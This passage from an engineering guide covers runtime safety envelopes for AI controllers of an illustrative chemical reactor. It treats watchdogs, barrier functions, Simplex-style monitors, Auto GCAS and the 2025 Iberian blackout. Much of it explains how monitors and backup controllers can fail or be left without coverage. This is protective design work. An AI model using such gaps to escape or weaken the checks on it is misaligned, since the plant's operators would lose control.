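After a power loss or software error, the pump has no reliable estimate of how much insulin is still active, so its automatic mode stays unavailable for five hours while it rebuilds one. A reactor monitor should likewise restart with its timer at the limit and keep the feed valve closed until a full recovery period has passed. If the timer restarted at zero, the monitor would treat the tank as empty of unreacted feed when it might hold 46 kg.

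### Time limits on the AI itself

If the AI stops sending commands, the plant keeps following the last one. A *watchdog timer* limits how long this can last. The software restarts the timer with a regular signal called a heartbeat, and if the timer runs out, separate hardware switches control from the AI to the backup controller. The watchdog needs its own clock because a fault that stalls the software may also stop the computer's clock.

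The general rule gives the setting. Suppose the AI stalls when the illustrative reactor is at 85 °C, the top of its normal range, and the cooling fails at the same moment. The tank warms by 2 °C per minute and has 10 °C to go before the high alarm. If the handover also takes a minute, the longest acceptable silence is:

10 ÷ 2 − 1 = 4 minutes

If the AI sends one command a minute, a three-minute watchdog tolerates two missed commands in a row and still acts in time. A much shorter setting would remove the AI from control at every brief network delay.

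A recommendation can also be too old to use. The insulin pump stops using a finger-prick result in its dose calculation after 12 minutes. NERC requires grid operators to make sure someone assesses the grid's state at least every 30 minutes. For the reactor, suppose the AI's advice is sound only while the temperature stays within 3 °C of the value the AI used. At the fastest normal warming of 1 °C per minute, the advice expires after three minutes.

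The three-minute limit should run from the oldest sensor reading used to produce the recommendation. Counting from when the recommendation appears on the screen would leave out any delay in calculating it. An operator who needs five minutes to judge a recommendation would always be approving an expired one, so the software should recalculate when the operator accepts and request approval again if the result has changed.

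Requests for approval need a default outcome in case nobody answers. If the pump's wearer enters a dose but doesn't confirm it within 30 seconds, the entry lapses and the pump delivers nothing. In a plant, an unanswered request should normally count as refused too, but this is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A request to increase the reactor's feed can lapse, but if the tank is warming, the AI should not have to wait for an answer before reducing the feed. The envelope can let it make that change without approval.

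Sometimes a lack of response should lead to escalation instead. If nobody responds within ten minutes to an alarm that the insulin pump has stopped delivery because of low glucose, its screen displays instructions for bystanders to call for emergency help. Software should also be unable to resubmit a lapsed request every few seconds, since a tired operator may eventually approve it just to clear the screen.

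The time allowed in backup mode is harder to calculate, because often no physical quantity builds up, only the risk of failure. Suppose the reactor's backup controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, and the plant's owners will accept a 1% chance of failure in any one period of backup operation. That allows about ten days. A month would raise the chance to about 3%. A failure might not cause harm, since the monitor still enforces the hard limits, but it would leave the plant with one fewer layer of protection.

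When the ten days run out, the monitor should move the reactor to its safe state unless someone outside the shift approves an extension in writing, with a reason and a new end date. If any operator could extend the limit with a click, it would have the same weakness as a timer that resets too easily. Returning control to the AI should require evidence that the original fault is gone, much as the pump requires a new blood test and other checks before it resumes automatic mode.

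A deadline for the repair also helps. NERC requires grid control centres to test the redundancy of their data links every 90 days and to begin restoring lost redundancy within two hours of a failed test. The rule sets no deadline for finishing the repair, so a plant that adopted it would need to add one.

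## Checking that the limits are safe in combination

The 105 °C hard limit on the example reactor is safe when the tank is full. In a half-full tank, each kilogram of feed has half as much liquid to heat, so it raises the temperature by 0.4 °C instead of 0.2 °C. The worst case from a reading of 105 °C is then:

105 + 2 (thermometer reads low) + 4 (feed arriving during the response) + 20 (unreacted feed) = 131 °C

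That is 11 °C above the damage point, yet the plant stayed within every limit. The monitor began closing the valve at 105 °C, the valve took the permitted minute to close, and the tank never held more than 50 kg of unreacted feed.

### Finding the gap

Each hard limit rests on assumptions, and something in the plant has to keep each assumption true. Listing each assumption beside whatever keeps it true is an easy way to find the ones that nothing does.

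| Assumption behind the 105 °C limit | What keeps it true |
|---|---|
| The thermometer is within 2 °C | Calibration, and comparison with a second thermometer |
| At most 10 kg of feed arrives during the response | The size of the valve, and regular tests of its closing time |
| The tank holds at most 50 kg of unreacted feed | The mass balance and the 8-minute timer |
| The tank is full | Nothing |

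Engineers can also set every variable to its worst permitted value at the same time and calculate the result. If the danger rises or falls steadily with each variable, the worst case is always at a corner of the envelope, where every variable is at one of its bounds. Three variables with two bounds each have 8 corners, and twenty have about a million, which a computer can check quickly. The reactor's envelope fails this test because it has no lower bound on the level. At a quarter of full contents, the peak temperature would be 155 °C.

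One fix is to allow full feed only when the tank is nearly full. The peak temperature in °C is 107 + 12/f, where f is the contents as a fraction of a full tank, so it stays below 120 °C only when f is above about 93%. The engineer would add an allowance for error in the level gauge. At lower levels the monitor has to limit the unreacted feed as well as the flow, since 50 kg of unreacted feed would heat a half-full tank from 105 to 127 °C even if the valve closed instantly. Capping the flow at 4.5 kg/min when the tank is half full would be enough, because the 8-minute timer would then limit the unreacted feed to about 26 kg and the peak would be just over 119 °C.

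The other repair is to lower the temperature limit as the level falls. At half contents the margin calculation gives 120 − 2 − 4 − 20 = 94 °C, or 93 °C if the engineer rounds down as before. This limit is safe but awkward, because a half-full tank without cooling warms by 4 °C per minute. If the operator needs five minutes to respond, the alarm must be 20 °C below the limit, at 74 °C, which is below the normal operating range. The first repair is better for this reactor, provided the crew has something harmless to fill the tank with before starting the feed.

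Other limits are based on the same 0.2 °C per kilogram and need the same check. The longest acceptable silence from the AI is four minutes for a full tank but only a minute and a half for a half-full one, so the three-minute watchdog is too slow.

### The recoverable set

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the backup controller can still keep the plant from reaching any damage point. Whether a state belongs to the set depends on the combination of its variables, so a list of separate bounds describes the set poorly.

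For the car heading towards a wall, Hobbs and colleagues work out the boundary of this set. If the car can brake at 1 metre per second squared, the highest speed from which it can stop is:

highest safe speed = √(2 × distance to the wall)

At 8 metres this is 4 metres per second, and at half a metre it is 1 metre per second. A fixed speed limit of 2 metres per second would be needlessly strict far from the wall and would allow a crash close to it.

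The *viability kernel* is the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the system safe. A real backup controller is simple by design and may recover from fewer states. The envelope should use this smaller set, because the backup controller is the one that will have to perform the recovery. Two plants with identical equipment can therefore have different recoverable sets if their backup controllers differ.

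### One condition for the reactor

For the illustrative reactor, a single formula can replace the separate limits on the hot side:

h = 118 − T − (0.2/f)(m + 10) ≥ 0

T is the measured temperature, m is the unreacted feed in kilograms, and f is the contents as a fraction of full. The constant 118 is the damage point minus the thermometer error, and 10 is the feed that can arrive while the valve closes. h is the number of degrees between the worst possible peak and the damage point.

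| State of the tank | T | m | f | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 80 °C | 0 kg | 1 | 36 |
| At the hard limit, full tank | 105 °C | 50 kg | 1 | 1 |
| At the hard limit, half-full tank | 105 °C | 50 kg | 0.5 | −11 |
| Left at 67 °C for an hour at full feed | 67 °C | 240 kg | 1 | 1 |

The second and fourth rows have the same h, so a full tank at 67 °C with 240 kg of unreacted feed is as close to a runaway as a tank at the hard limit, even though the first tank is 38 °C cooler.

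Every state with h above zero is recoverable. Once the valve starts to close, at most 10 kg more feed can enter, and the unreacted feed can release its heat only once. The formula includes the heat from all of this feed but leaves out the cooling, so the true recoverable set is somewhat larger than the set with h above zero.

The joint condition can also be looser than the fixed limit. A full tank with no unreacted feed could safely reach a reading of 116 °C. Engineers would probably keep the 105 °C limit anyway, because h depends on an estimate of the unreacted feed, and the fixed limit still gives some protection if that estimate is wrong.

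### Control barrier functions

A monitor could let the AI do as it likes until h reaches zero and then close the valve. A *control barrier function* restrains the controller earlier. It is a function such as h, together with a rule that h may fall only at a rate that shrinks to zero at the boundary:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The constant γ (gamma) sets how quickly the controller may approach the boundary. The rule lets h fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it is 0, so a plant that starts inside the boundary stays inside.

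In the reactor, the rule becomes a limit on the feed. Let u be the feed in kg/min and c the rate at which the jacket cools the contents, in °C per minute. When a kilogram of stored feed reacts, T rises and m falls, and the two effects on h cancel. Only new feed and cooling are left:

rate of change of h = c − (0.2/f) × u

Putting this into the rule and solving for the feed gives:

u ≤ (f/0.2) × (c + γh)

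The speed of the reaction, which is hard to measure, has dropped out. With γ at 0.1 per minute and no cooling at all, the highest permitted feed is:

| h | Full tank | Half-full tank |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 kg/min | 10 kg/min |
| 20 | 10 kg/min | 5 kg/min |
| 10 | 5 kg/min | 2.5 kg/min |
| 2 | 1 kg/min | 0.5 kg/min |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the cooling fails in a full tank at 80 °C, the AI can keep full feed for eight minutes. After that, the permitted feed halves about every seven minutes. When the cooling works normally, c is large enough that the rule rarely restricts anything.

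A higher γ lets the AI run freely for longer but requires a sharper correction later. With γ at 1 per minute, a full tank without cooling could receive full feed until h fell to 2.

The software that applies the rule usually makes the smallest change to the AI's command that satisfies the rule. If the rule allows a flow of at most 5 kg/min through a valve, the software reduces a command of 8 to 5 and leaves a command of 4 unchanged. With several actuators and several limits, the software has to find the permitted combination of settings closest to the AI's commands, which it can do by solving a small optimisation problem at each step.

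### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematics guarantees that h stays above zero only in the model. For a real plant the guarantee needs four further things.

The model has to be adequate. Suppose a supplier changes the feed and each kilogram now heats a full tank by 0.25 °C. A tank reading 105 °C with 50 kg unreacted could then reach 122 °C, while the monitor still calculates h = 1. Hobbs and colleagues recommend modelling a range of possible behaviour instead of a single case and proving safety for the whole range. In the reactor, that means using the highest heating figure any permitted feed could have.

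The engineers have to know how large the disturbances can be, because the formula for h has no term for outside heat. If steam leaked into the jacket and warmed the tank by 1 °C per minute, h would fall faster than the monitor calculated.

The actuators must be strong enough to counteract those disturbances. With that leak and no cooling, h falls by 1 °C per minute even when the valve is shut. The rule allows a fall that fast only while h is at least 10 °C. Below that, no feed setting satisfies the rule, and the tank keeps warming. The plant needs a way to remove the heat, because a better formula wouldn't stop the warming.

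Finally, at every step there has to be a permitted action that satisfies all the limits at once. Checking each limit separately isn't enough, because two limits may need opposite actions. For example, full cooling protects a hot tank, but at 66 °C it would keep stored feed from reacting. If the only controls are feed and cooling, engineers have to check that, for each state the envelope permits, some combination of the two satisfies every limit.

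The calculation also has to run often enough. Suppose γ is 2 per minute and the monitor recalculates once a minute. At h = 1 °C, the rule permits h to fall by 2 °C per minute, so the plant could cross the boundary before the next calculation.

### Reachability analysis

The formula for h was easy to find because this reactor is simple. When engineers can't write one down, they can use *reachability analysis* to calculate the recoverable set. Working forwards, the analyst starts from a set of states and computes every state the plant could reach under any permitted commands and disturbances. If none of those states is a damage point, the starting set is safe. Working backwards, the analyst starts from the damage points and finds every state from which the plant can no longer avoid them.

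A common method divides the range of each variable into steps and solves the equations at every point of the resulting grid. With 100 steps per variable, the cost grows like this:

| Variables | Grid points | Time for one pass at a million points per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 6 | 1 trillion | about 12 days |
| 10 | 100 billion billion | about 3 million years |

The example reactor has three variables, but a distillation column may need dozens. Faster methods exist for plants whose equations have a convenient form. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these methods generally don't scale to complex plants and the sets they produce can be much smaller than the true recoverable set. A set that is too small is safe but restricts the AI more than necessary.

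The alternative is to calculate less, while the plant is running. The monitor simulates only what would happen if the backup controller took over now. The present state is recoverable if the simulated plant stays within every limit and ends in a state already known to be safe. For the reactor, that could be a cold tank with the feed closed and no unreacted feed left inside.

Simulating one path takes much less computation than using a grid, and engineers can update the model without recomputing a whole set. But the prediction gets less reliable the further ahead it runs, because small measurement errors grow. The simulation also checks the path only at intervals, so it could miss a brief excursion beyond the limits between checks. A larger known safe region shortens the path, so it helps to work out as much of that region as possible beforehand.

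### Barrier functions in recent work

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes barrier functions for self-driving laboratories, in which an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. It addresses the risk that a language model can write a correctly formed procedure that is still dangerous to run. Each hazard, such as temperature or collisions, has its own function, and the laboratory must satisfy all of them at once. A filter makes the smallest correction to the AI's command that meets this requirement.

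Laboratory commands are discrete, and the state can drift while a robot carries one out, so the framework also simulates each operation and checks it against the limits before the equipment moves. The framework is a design, and the evaluation described in the abstract scores AI models on a laboratory-safety benchmark, where they do badly. Their low scores are a good reason to put limits outside the model, but the evaluation doesn't test whether a barrier function can keep a real reaction within its limits.

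Two other proposals have gone as far as software tests, both outside industrial plants. *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter between an untrusted controller and the queues of a computer network. When no action satisfies every limit, the filter reports this, switches to a fallback that breaks the limits as little as possible, and records the size of the violation. It withholds its guarantee in this case and also when information it needs is missing. A plant monitor should do the same, because an operator cannot tell a filter that silently picks the least bad action from one that is working.

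Bilal and colleagues also allow for equipment that delivers less than the controller asked for. They measure the shortfall during a calibration period and use a figure near the worst they observed. They stop updating that figure when conditions are unstable, so that those conditions can't loosen the limits. The same method would suit a cooling valve that delivers only part of its rated flow. Bilal and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated network and left tests on real equipment to future work.

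*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) studies a pilot and an automatic system flying together. Its filter always has a permitted action, because the design ensures that switching off the automation satisfies every limit. Closing the feed valve does the same for h in the illustrative reactor, as long as nothing else is heating the tank. Plants where stopping is dangerous don't have this option. Uzun and Yildiz's method kept its limits from drifting under four kinds of harmful assistance in a simulation of an F-16 with a mathematical model of the pilot.

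None of this evidence comes from an operating chemical plant. Engineers can already use barrier functions as a sound way to state a joint limit and check it on paper, but the case for relying on one as a plant's main protection is much weaker. *Safe-SDL* mentions barrier functions learned from data, which would make the limit itself a trained component.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electrical power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that 55 million people were affected. Most of the generators that disconnected first did so as protection against high voltage, which is reasonable for a single plant. But together, those disconnections raised the voltage for the plants that remained.

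The mechanism depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one can produce it. Most wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage.

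When a plant that had been absorbing reactive power disconnected, the grid lost that absorption, and the lines that had carried the plant's output became more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage and brought other plants closer to their own disconnection limits.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
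| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |

The second disconnection came 19 seconds after the first, and the third group followed about a second later. By 12:33:19 the two countries were losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a trade-press account of the official report, puts the total loss at more than 2.5 GW in about 78 seconds.

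A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators carried out the official investigation. Its chairs came from two operators that the blackout hadn't affected, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a page from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel found no single cause and did not assign liability. None of the causes it lists involves an AI.

Some of the danger came from measures taken to solve a different problem. In the half hour before the collapse, the grid went through two periods of oscillation. Operators responded by reconnecting lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some shunt reactors, the coils that absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the slides for the panel's press briefing, confirms that these measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage,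 which stayed within the permitted range. At 12:32 about 58% of the shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the rest by hand and didn't have time to do so.

### Which settings met the rules

Some of the settings that fed the cascade complied with the Spanish rules, and others did not.

| Setting or practice | Did it meet the rules? |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in proportion to output | Yes |
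| The 400 kV grid may at times run at up to 435 kV | Yes |
| Generators may disconnect above 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age | Yes |
| Some generators disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allow | No |
| Some large conventional generators miss their reactive-power target more than a quarter of the time | No, unless they had an exemption |

The second and third rows show the same mistake as the half-full tank. A grid limit of 435 kV may be tolerable for the lines, and a disconnection limit of 435 kV may be right for an older generator. Together, they leave no margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which older generators may disconnect. For newer generators, the margin is 5 kV. Portugal caps the same grid at 420 kV.

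The panel also found protection that acted instantly, when a short delay would have let a brief voltage spike pass. We can't tell from its published findings how much of the cascade came from settings that broke the rules. pv magazine reports that the experts couldn't find the cause of some disconnections because of gaps in the data. But better compliance alone would have left the narrow margin and the fixed proportion in place, so a similar cascade could probably still have started.

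The emergency systems had a related weakness. They were designed to handle a shortage of generation by automatically disconnecting customers when the frequency fell. Their designers had not planned for a cascade driven by high voltage. Customers' equipment usually absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it tends to raise the voltage further.

The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the report's finding that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept the two countries in step with the rest of Europe. The panel recommends that Spain keep its grid at or below 420 kV, that generators respond to the voltage itself, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that grid operators check each generator's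 protection settings.

An industrial site can have the same kind of interaction on a smaller scale, so a joint check has to include the protective actions as well as the limits. Suppose three copies of the illustrative reactor share a pump that can fully cool only one of them. One reactor reaches 105 °C, closes its feed valve and takes most of the water. The other two warm up and shut down in turn. None reaches 120 °C, because the engineer calculated the 105 °C limit assuming no cooling. If the engineer had relied on full cooling to justify a higher limit, the first shutdown could have pushed the other two past the damage point.

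## Enforcing the envelope while the AI is running

Suppose the example reactor is half full, a level at which the envelope allows 4.5 kg/min of feed, and its AI commands 6 kg/min. Some device has to compare the two numbers and change the command before it reaches the valve. It has to do this every few seconds for years, even when the AI, a thermometer or the device itself has failed.

### From the sensor to the valve

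ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) divides this work among four components. The standards body wrote it for drones, but the arrangement also suits a plant. One cycle in the reactor would go like this:

1. The *input manager* checks the measurements. It rejects readings that are too old or out of range, compares the two thermometers, and passes on only what it can vouch for.
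2. The AI, working from its own instruments, proposes 6 kg/min.
3. The *safety monitor* compares the plant's condition and the proposed command with the envelope, and finds the command too high.
4. The *switch* sends one command to the valve. This is either the AI's command or a replacement from a *recovery function*, which may be a full backup controller or just a rule that substitutes 4.5 kg/min.

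The monitor then reads the valve's position to confirm that the valve has moved as commanded.

A monitor can watch the plant, the AI's commands, or both. *ASTM F3269*, an account by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, describes both arrangements. The reactor needs both because its cooling can fail even when the AI makes no mistakes, and because a monitor on the commands can catch a bad one before the plant responds to it.

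The standard's *trigger threshold* corresponds to the hard limit, and its *predefined bound* to the damage point. For the reactor's temperature, these would be 105 °C and 120 °C. ASTM counts any violation of the bound as a failure of the protective system. By that rule, the system has worked properly if the reactor reaches 107 °C and cools down again, but it has failed if the reactor reaches 121 °C, however bad the AI's commands were.

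### Four ways to respond

| Response | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp the command to the nearest permitted value | One command breaks a fixed limit and the AI otherwise works | It ignores interactions between commands and leaves a faulty AI in control |
| Make the smallest safe correction | Several commands or limits interact, and engineers have a good model of the plant | The model is wrong, or no permitted command exists |
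| Hand over to the backup controller | The AI is silent, erratic or using bad data, and the plant can safely keep running | The handover comes too late, or the backup has the same fault |
| Shut down | The plant reaches a hard limit, or the monitor can't tell what condition it is in | Stopping is itself dangerous |

Clamping is easy to check because it only compares each command with its limit, but it works poorly when commands depend on each other. For example, a plant might have two feeds that must enter in a ratio of 2 to 1, with a limit of 4.5 kg/min on the first. If the AI commands 6 and 3 kg/min, a clamp sends 4.5 and 3, which leaves 0.75 kg/min of the second feed with nothing to react with. A filter that makes the smallest safe correction would send 4.5 and 2.25, if its designers had included the ratio among its limits.

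Hobbs and colleagues also describe smooth clamps, which gradually reduce a command as it nears the limit. These are gentler on equipment, but they alter safe commands too. If the limit is 1, for example, one common formula reduces a command of 0.5 to 0.46.

A filter that makes the smallest safe correction to the AI's command, usually with a barrier function, interferes least with a competent AI, but it must solve an optimisation problem at every step. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the optimisation can become infeasible or perform poorly while the system is running. The filter therefore needs a fallback for when this happens.

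A handover is better when the AI itself is in doubt. Suppose the reactor's backup controller holds the feed at 3 kg/min and adjusts only the cooling. The plant makes less product, but even if the cooling then fails completely, a full tank warms by 0.6 °C per minute and would take 25 minutes to go from 90 °C to the hard limit. A PID controller that has sat idle for a week may still hold an accumulated error from its last run and jerk the valve as it takes over, so it should start from the valve's present position.

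Shutdown is the right response at 105 °C, but it would be a poor response to a single excessive command because every shutdown leads to a restart with its own risks. Shutdown is not an option for an aircraft in flight.

Engineers can combine the four in order of severity. If the reactor's AI sends one command a minute, the monitor might clamp an occasional bad one, hand over after ten corrections in an hour, and shut down at any hard limit. Without the handover, the clamp could hide a broken model for months. The 2017 edition of ASTM's practice similarly notes that repeated use of the recovery function in one flight mission may indicate that the complex function isn't performing properly.

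### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler one. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper on upgrading control systems safely. Lui Sha, who co-wrote it, later described the approach as "using simplicity to control complexity". The high-performance controller runs the plant most of the time and needs no proof of safety. The simpler controller may perform worse, but engineers have verified it. Decision logic switches to the simpler controller while that controller can still recover the plant.

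*Run-time assurance* is the broader term for checking a system while it operates. Aviation has traditionally used *design-time assurance*, in which developers show before the first flight that every component meets its requirements. ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative or addition to this process for functions too complex or too poorly documented to pass design-time assurance.

Most of the safety case then depends on the protective components. Nagarajan and colleagues, writing about the draft of the 2021 edition, say that these components need the same level of assurance as the function the AI performs. If an error in that function could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet the most demanding level. This approach is still worthwhile when the monitor is a page of arithmetic and the AI is a neural network with millions of parameters, but it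 wouldn't be if the monitor became nearly as complicated as the controller.

The draft also requires *coverage*, which means that every point where the AI may operate must have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, designers must add it or forbid the AI to operate there. Suppose the reactor's monitor works at any level, but the backup controller becomes unstable when the tank is less than half full. The AI may then operate only when the tank is at least half full, even if it handles a nearly empty tank well.

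The standard allows a human to act as the complex function or as a recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learning autopilot with two backups, first an automatic one and then the pilot, who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. In a plant, an operator can count as a backup only if the process leaves enough time to act, which for the reactor means at least five minutes.

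### What a proof of the switch covers

Researchers at NASA have proved mathematically that a Simplex design keeps a system safe under stated conditions. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, wrote the design in a formal language and used a theorem prover, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Their general rule reduces the safety of the whole system to three smaller claims:

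- The system starts in a safe state, in which either the AI may run or the backup can take over.
- While the AI runs under monitoring, the system stays safe, and whenever the AI has to stop, the system is in a state that the backup can handle.
- From any such state, the backup keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

If the backup can return control to the AI, the proof needs a fourth claim, that the backup does so only when the condition for running the AI holds.

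The proof needs only limits on what the AI's commands can do, such as a drone's top speed, so these claims don't need to cover how the AI chooses its commands. The corresponding limit in the reactor is that the valve can't pass more than 10 kg/min, whatever the AI commands.

The analysis includes the gap between checks, which is easy to forget. In one of Slagel and colleagues' three examples, an AI flies a drone inside a circular zone. Once the drone leaves the circle, a backup controller turns it round and flies it back to the centre. A ring around the circle has to be wide enough to contain the overshoot and the turn:

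width of ring = top speed × time between checks + 2 × turning radius

With an illustrative top speed of 28 metres per second and turning radius of 100 metres, the ring must be 228 metres wide if the monitor checks every second, and 340 metres wide if it checks every five seconds. The reactor's one-minute response time also has to include the wait for the monitor's next check, because the minute starts when the temperature crosses the limit. If the valve takes 50 seconds to close, the monitor has at most 10 seconds to detect the crossing and send the command.

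A proof like this can expose a missing assumption, and the work on another drone example revealed an upper limit on the time between checks. But the proof applies only to the model. Slagel and colleagues don't address the difficulties of deploying run-time assurance in industry, where a valve can stick or a technician can wire a sensor to the wrong terminal.

### When nobody can verify the backup either

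The original Simplex architecture requires a backup controller that engineers have proved safe. This requirement is hard to meet when the safe action depends on the situation, as it does for a group of vehicles that must avoid one another. Mehmood and colleagues drop it and instead check the backup's plans while the system runs.

At each step, the AI proposes one command. The backup controller extends it into a complete plan, such as carrying out the command and then steering clear of everyone. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the system safe indefinitely, the module stores it and sends the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module continues the plan it stored earlier. The system always has a plan that passed the check, provided it starts with one.

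Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle, with neural networks for collision avoidance. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen. A margin of half a foot was enough because the module could predict the simulated aircraft very well, but real aircraft would need an allowance for wind and sensor error. The team included such errors in a separate test with seven simulated robots, where the extra calculation took about two milliseconds.

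The method requires trust in the plant model and the module that checks the plans, instead of trust in the backup controller. It would be a poor choice for the example reactor, because anyone can verify the backup plan "close the feed valve". It makes more sense for a plant whose shutdown sequence depends on what each unit is doing at the time.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-documented system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded, and the instructor in another aircraft shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover, but he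 was unconscious and couldn't respond. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When that path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer, the system starts the recovery. The F-16 has only one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5 g. Its designers chose a single fixed manoeuvre because it is easier to verify than calculating the best escape for each situation, and because pilots already knew it from their training.

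The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. They put collisions last because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't prevent any collisions when it is off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible, because an alert pilot would have acted by then.

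*Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a set of NASA slides by Hook and Skoog, reports that the ground-collision avoidance system entered the F-16 fleet in 2014–15 and the F-35 in late 2019, and had been credited with saving nine lives by the time of the slides. This is good evidence that an independent monitor with one simple recovery can work in daily service. The slides don't give the number of false activations or missed collisions, so they don't show how reliable the system is. Conditions also favoured it, because the same manoeuvre suits nearly every dive, and terrain is fixed and better mapped than the hazards in most plants.

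The 1.5-second figure shouldn't carry over to an AI controller. It is meant to avoid annoying a competent human who can turn off the envelope protection. If the system is properly engineered, an AI can't turn it off, and intervening early only loses some production. False trips still matter, though, because the plant's crew can turn off the protection.

### Why the monitor needs its own equipment

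If the monitor reads the same thermometer as the AI, it will miss errors caused by that thermometer, as in the earlier example of the drifting thermometer. Sharing a processor is also risky, because a program that uses up the memory can stop both the AI and the monitor. The monitor should have its own processor, power supply and wiring to the valve.

The AI needs write permission only for its proposed command. It may read the limits, but it should not be able to change them, the monitor's inputs or the switch. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network to an AI without giving it lasting access back in. An AI that writes setpoints needs a way in, but engineers can restrict that connection to a single number and check its range at the receiving end. CISA also advises logging the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person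 or another machine.

Some controllers are too small or too cheap for a second computer. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) puts the check in a region of the controller's own processor that ordinary programs can't alter. This region holds the controller's inputs and settings, a check on its outputs, and the action to take if the check fails. The control software stays outside because more code would make the region harder to verify, and every software update would require opening it to changes.

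In reported tests on a controller for a car's anti-lock brakes, the check added very little computing time. How soon it detected an attack depended on how far the altered output was from the correct one. The method assumes that readings arriving over the car's network are genuine, and the check would still stop if the processor failed. The method is therefore a sensible defence against tampering, but it doesn't replace separate hardware where a fault could kill someone.

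### Safety instrumented systems

Many chemical plants already have an independent protective layer called a *safety instrumented system*, a set of sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, requires them to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that faults there can't compromise the protection. An AI controller belongs in the ordinary control system.

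In the example reactor, the 105 °C trip would go in the safety instrumented system, with its own thermometer and shutoff valve. The checks on the AI's commands, such as the feed cap and the handover rule, could run in a second monitor on the control side. Those checks change more often and need more information than the trip does, which are good reasons to keep them out of the last line of defence.

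An owner might think that the second monitor is unnecessary, because the safety instrumented system will catch anything serious. The arithmetic is against this. The standard grades a protective function by how often it fails when the plant needs it, and a function of the second grade may fail up to once in 100 times. The chance of an accident also depends on how often the plant needs it:

| How often the reactor reaches 105 °C | Expected time between failures to trip |
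|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 2,000 years |
| Once a year | 100 years |
| Once a month | about 8 years |

An AI that repeatedly trips the last limit can use up the protection that limit was meant to provide, even if every component meets its specification. The control-side monitor is useful because it makes those trips rare.

### When the monitor fails

A failed monitor may raise no alarms, just like a working monitor when nothing is wrong. To guard against this, the reactor's feed valve has a spring that closes it whenever the monitor's continuous signal stops, as it would if the monitor lost power. This reduces production somewhat and covers only obvious failures. If the monitor keeps sending the signal but compares temperatures with the wrong number, the fault will go unnoticed until somebody tests the monitor.

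Auto GCAS does the opposite. It must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Its designers worried, for example, that a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The designs differ because closing a feed valve by mistake is nearly harmless, while a pull-up at the wrong moment can kill the pilot. Engineers should therefore ask what an unwanted protective action would do before deciding which way the monitor should fail.

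### Rapid switching and the return of control

Suppose the reactor's monitor switches control to the backup at 90 °C and returns it to the AI as soon as the reading falls below 90 °C. If the AI's policy tends to warm the tank, the temperature will hover around 90 °C and control may switch between the two controllers many times a minute. This rapid switching, which engineers call *chatter*, wears out valves and gives neither controller enough time to settle the plant.

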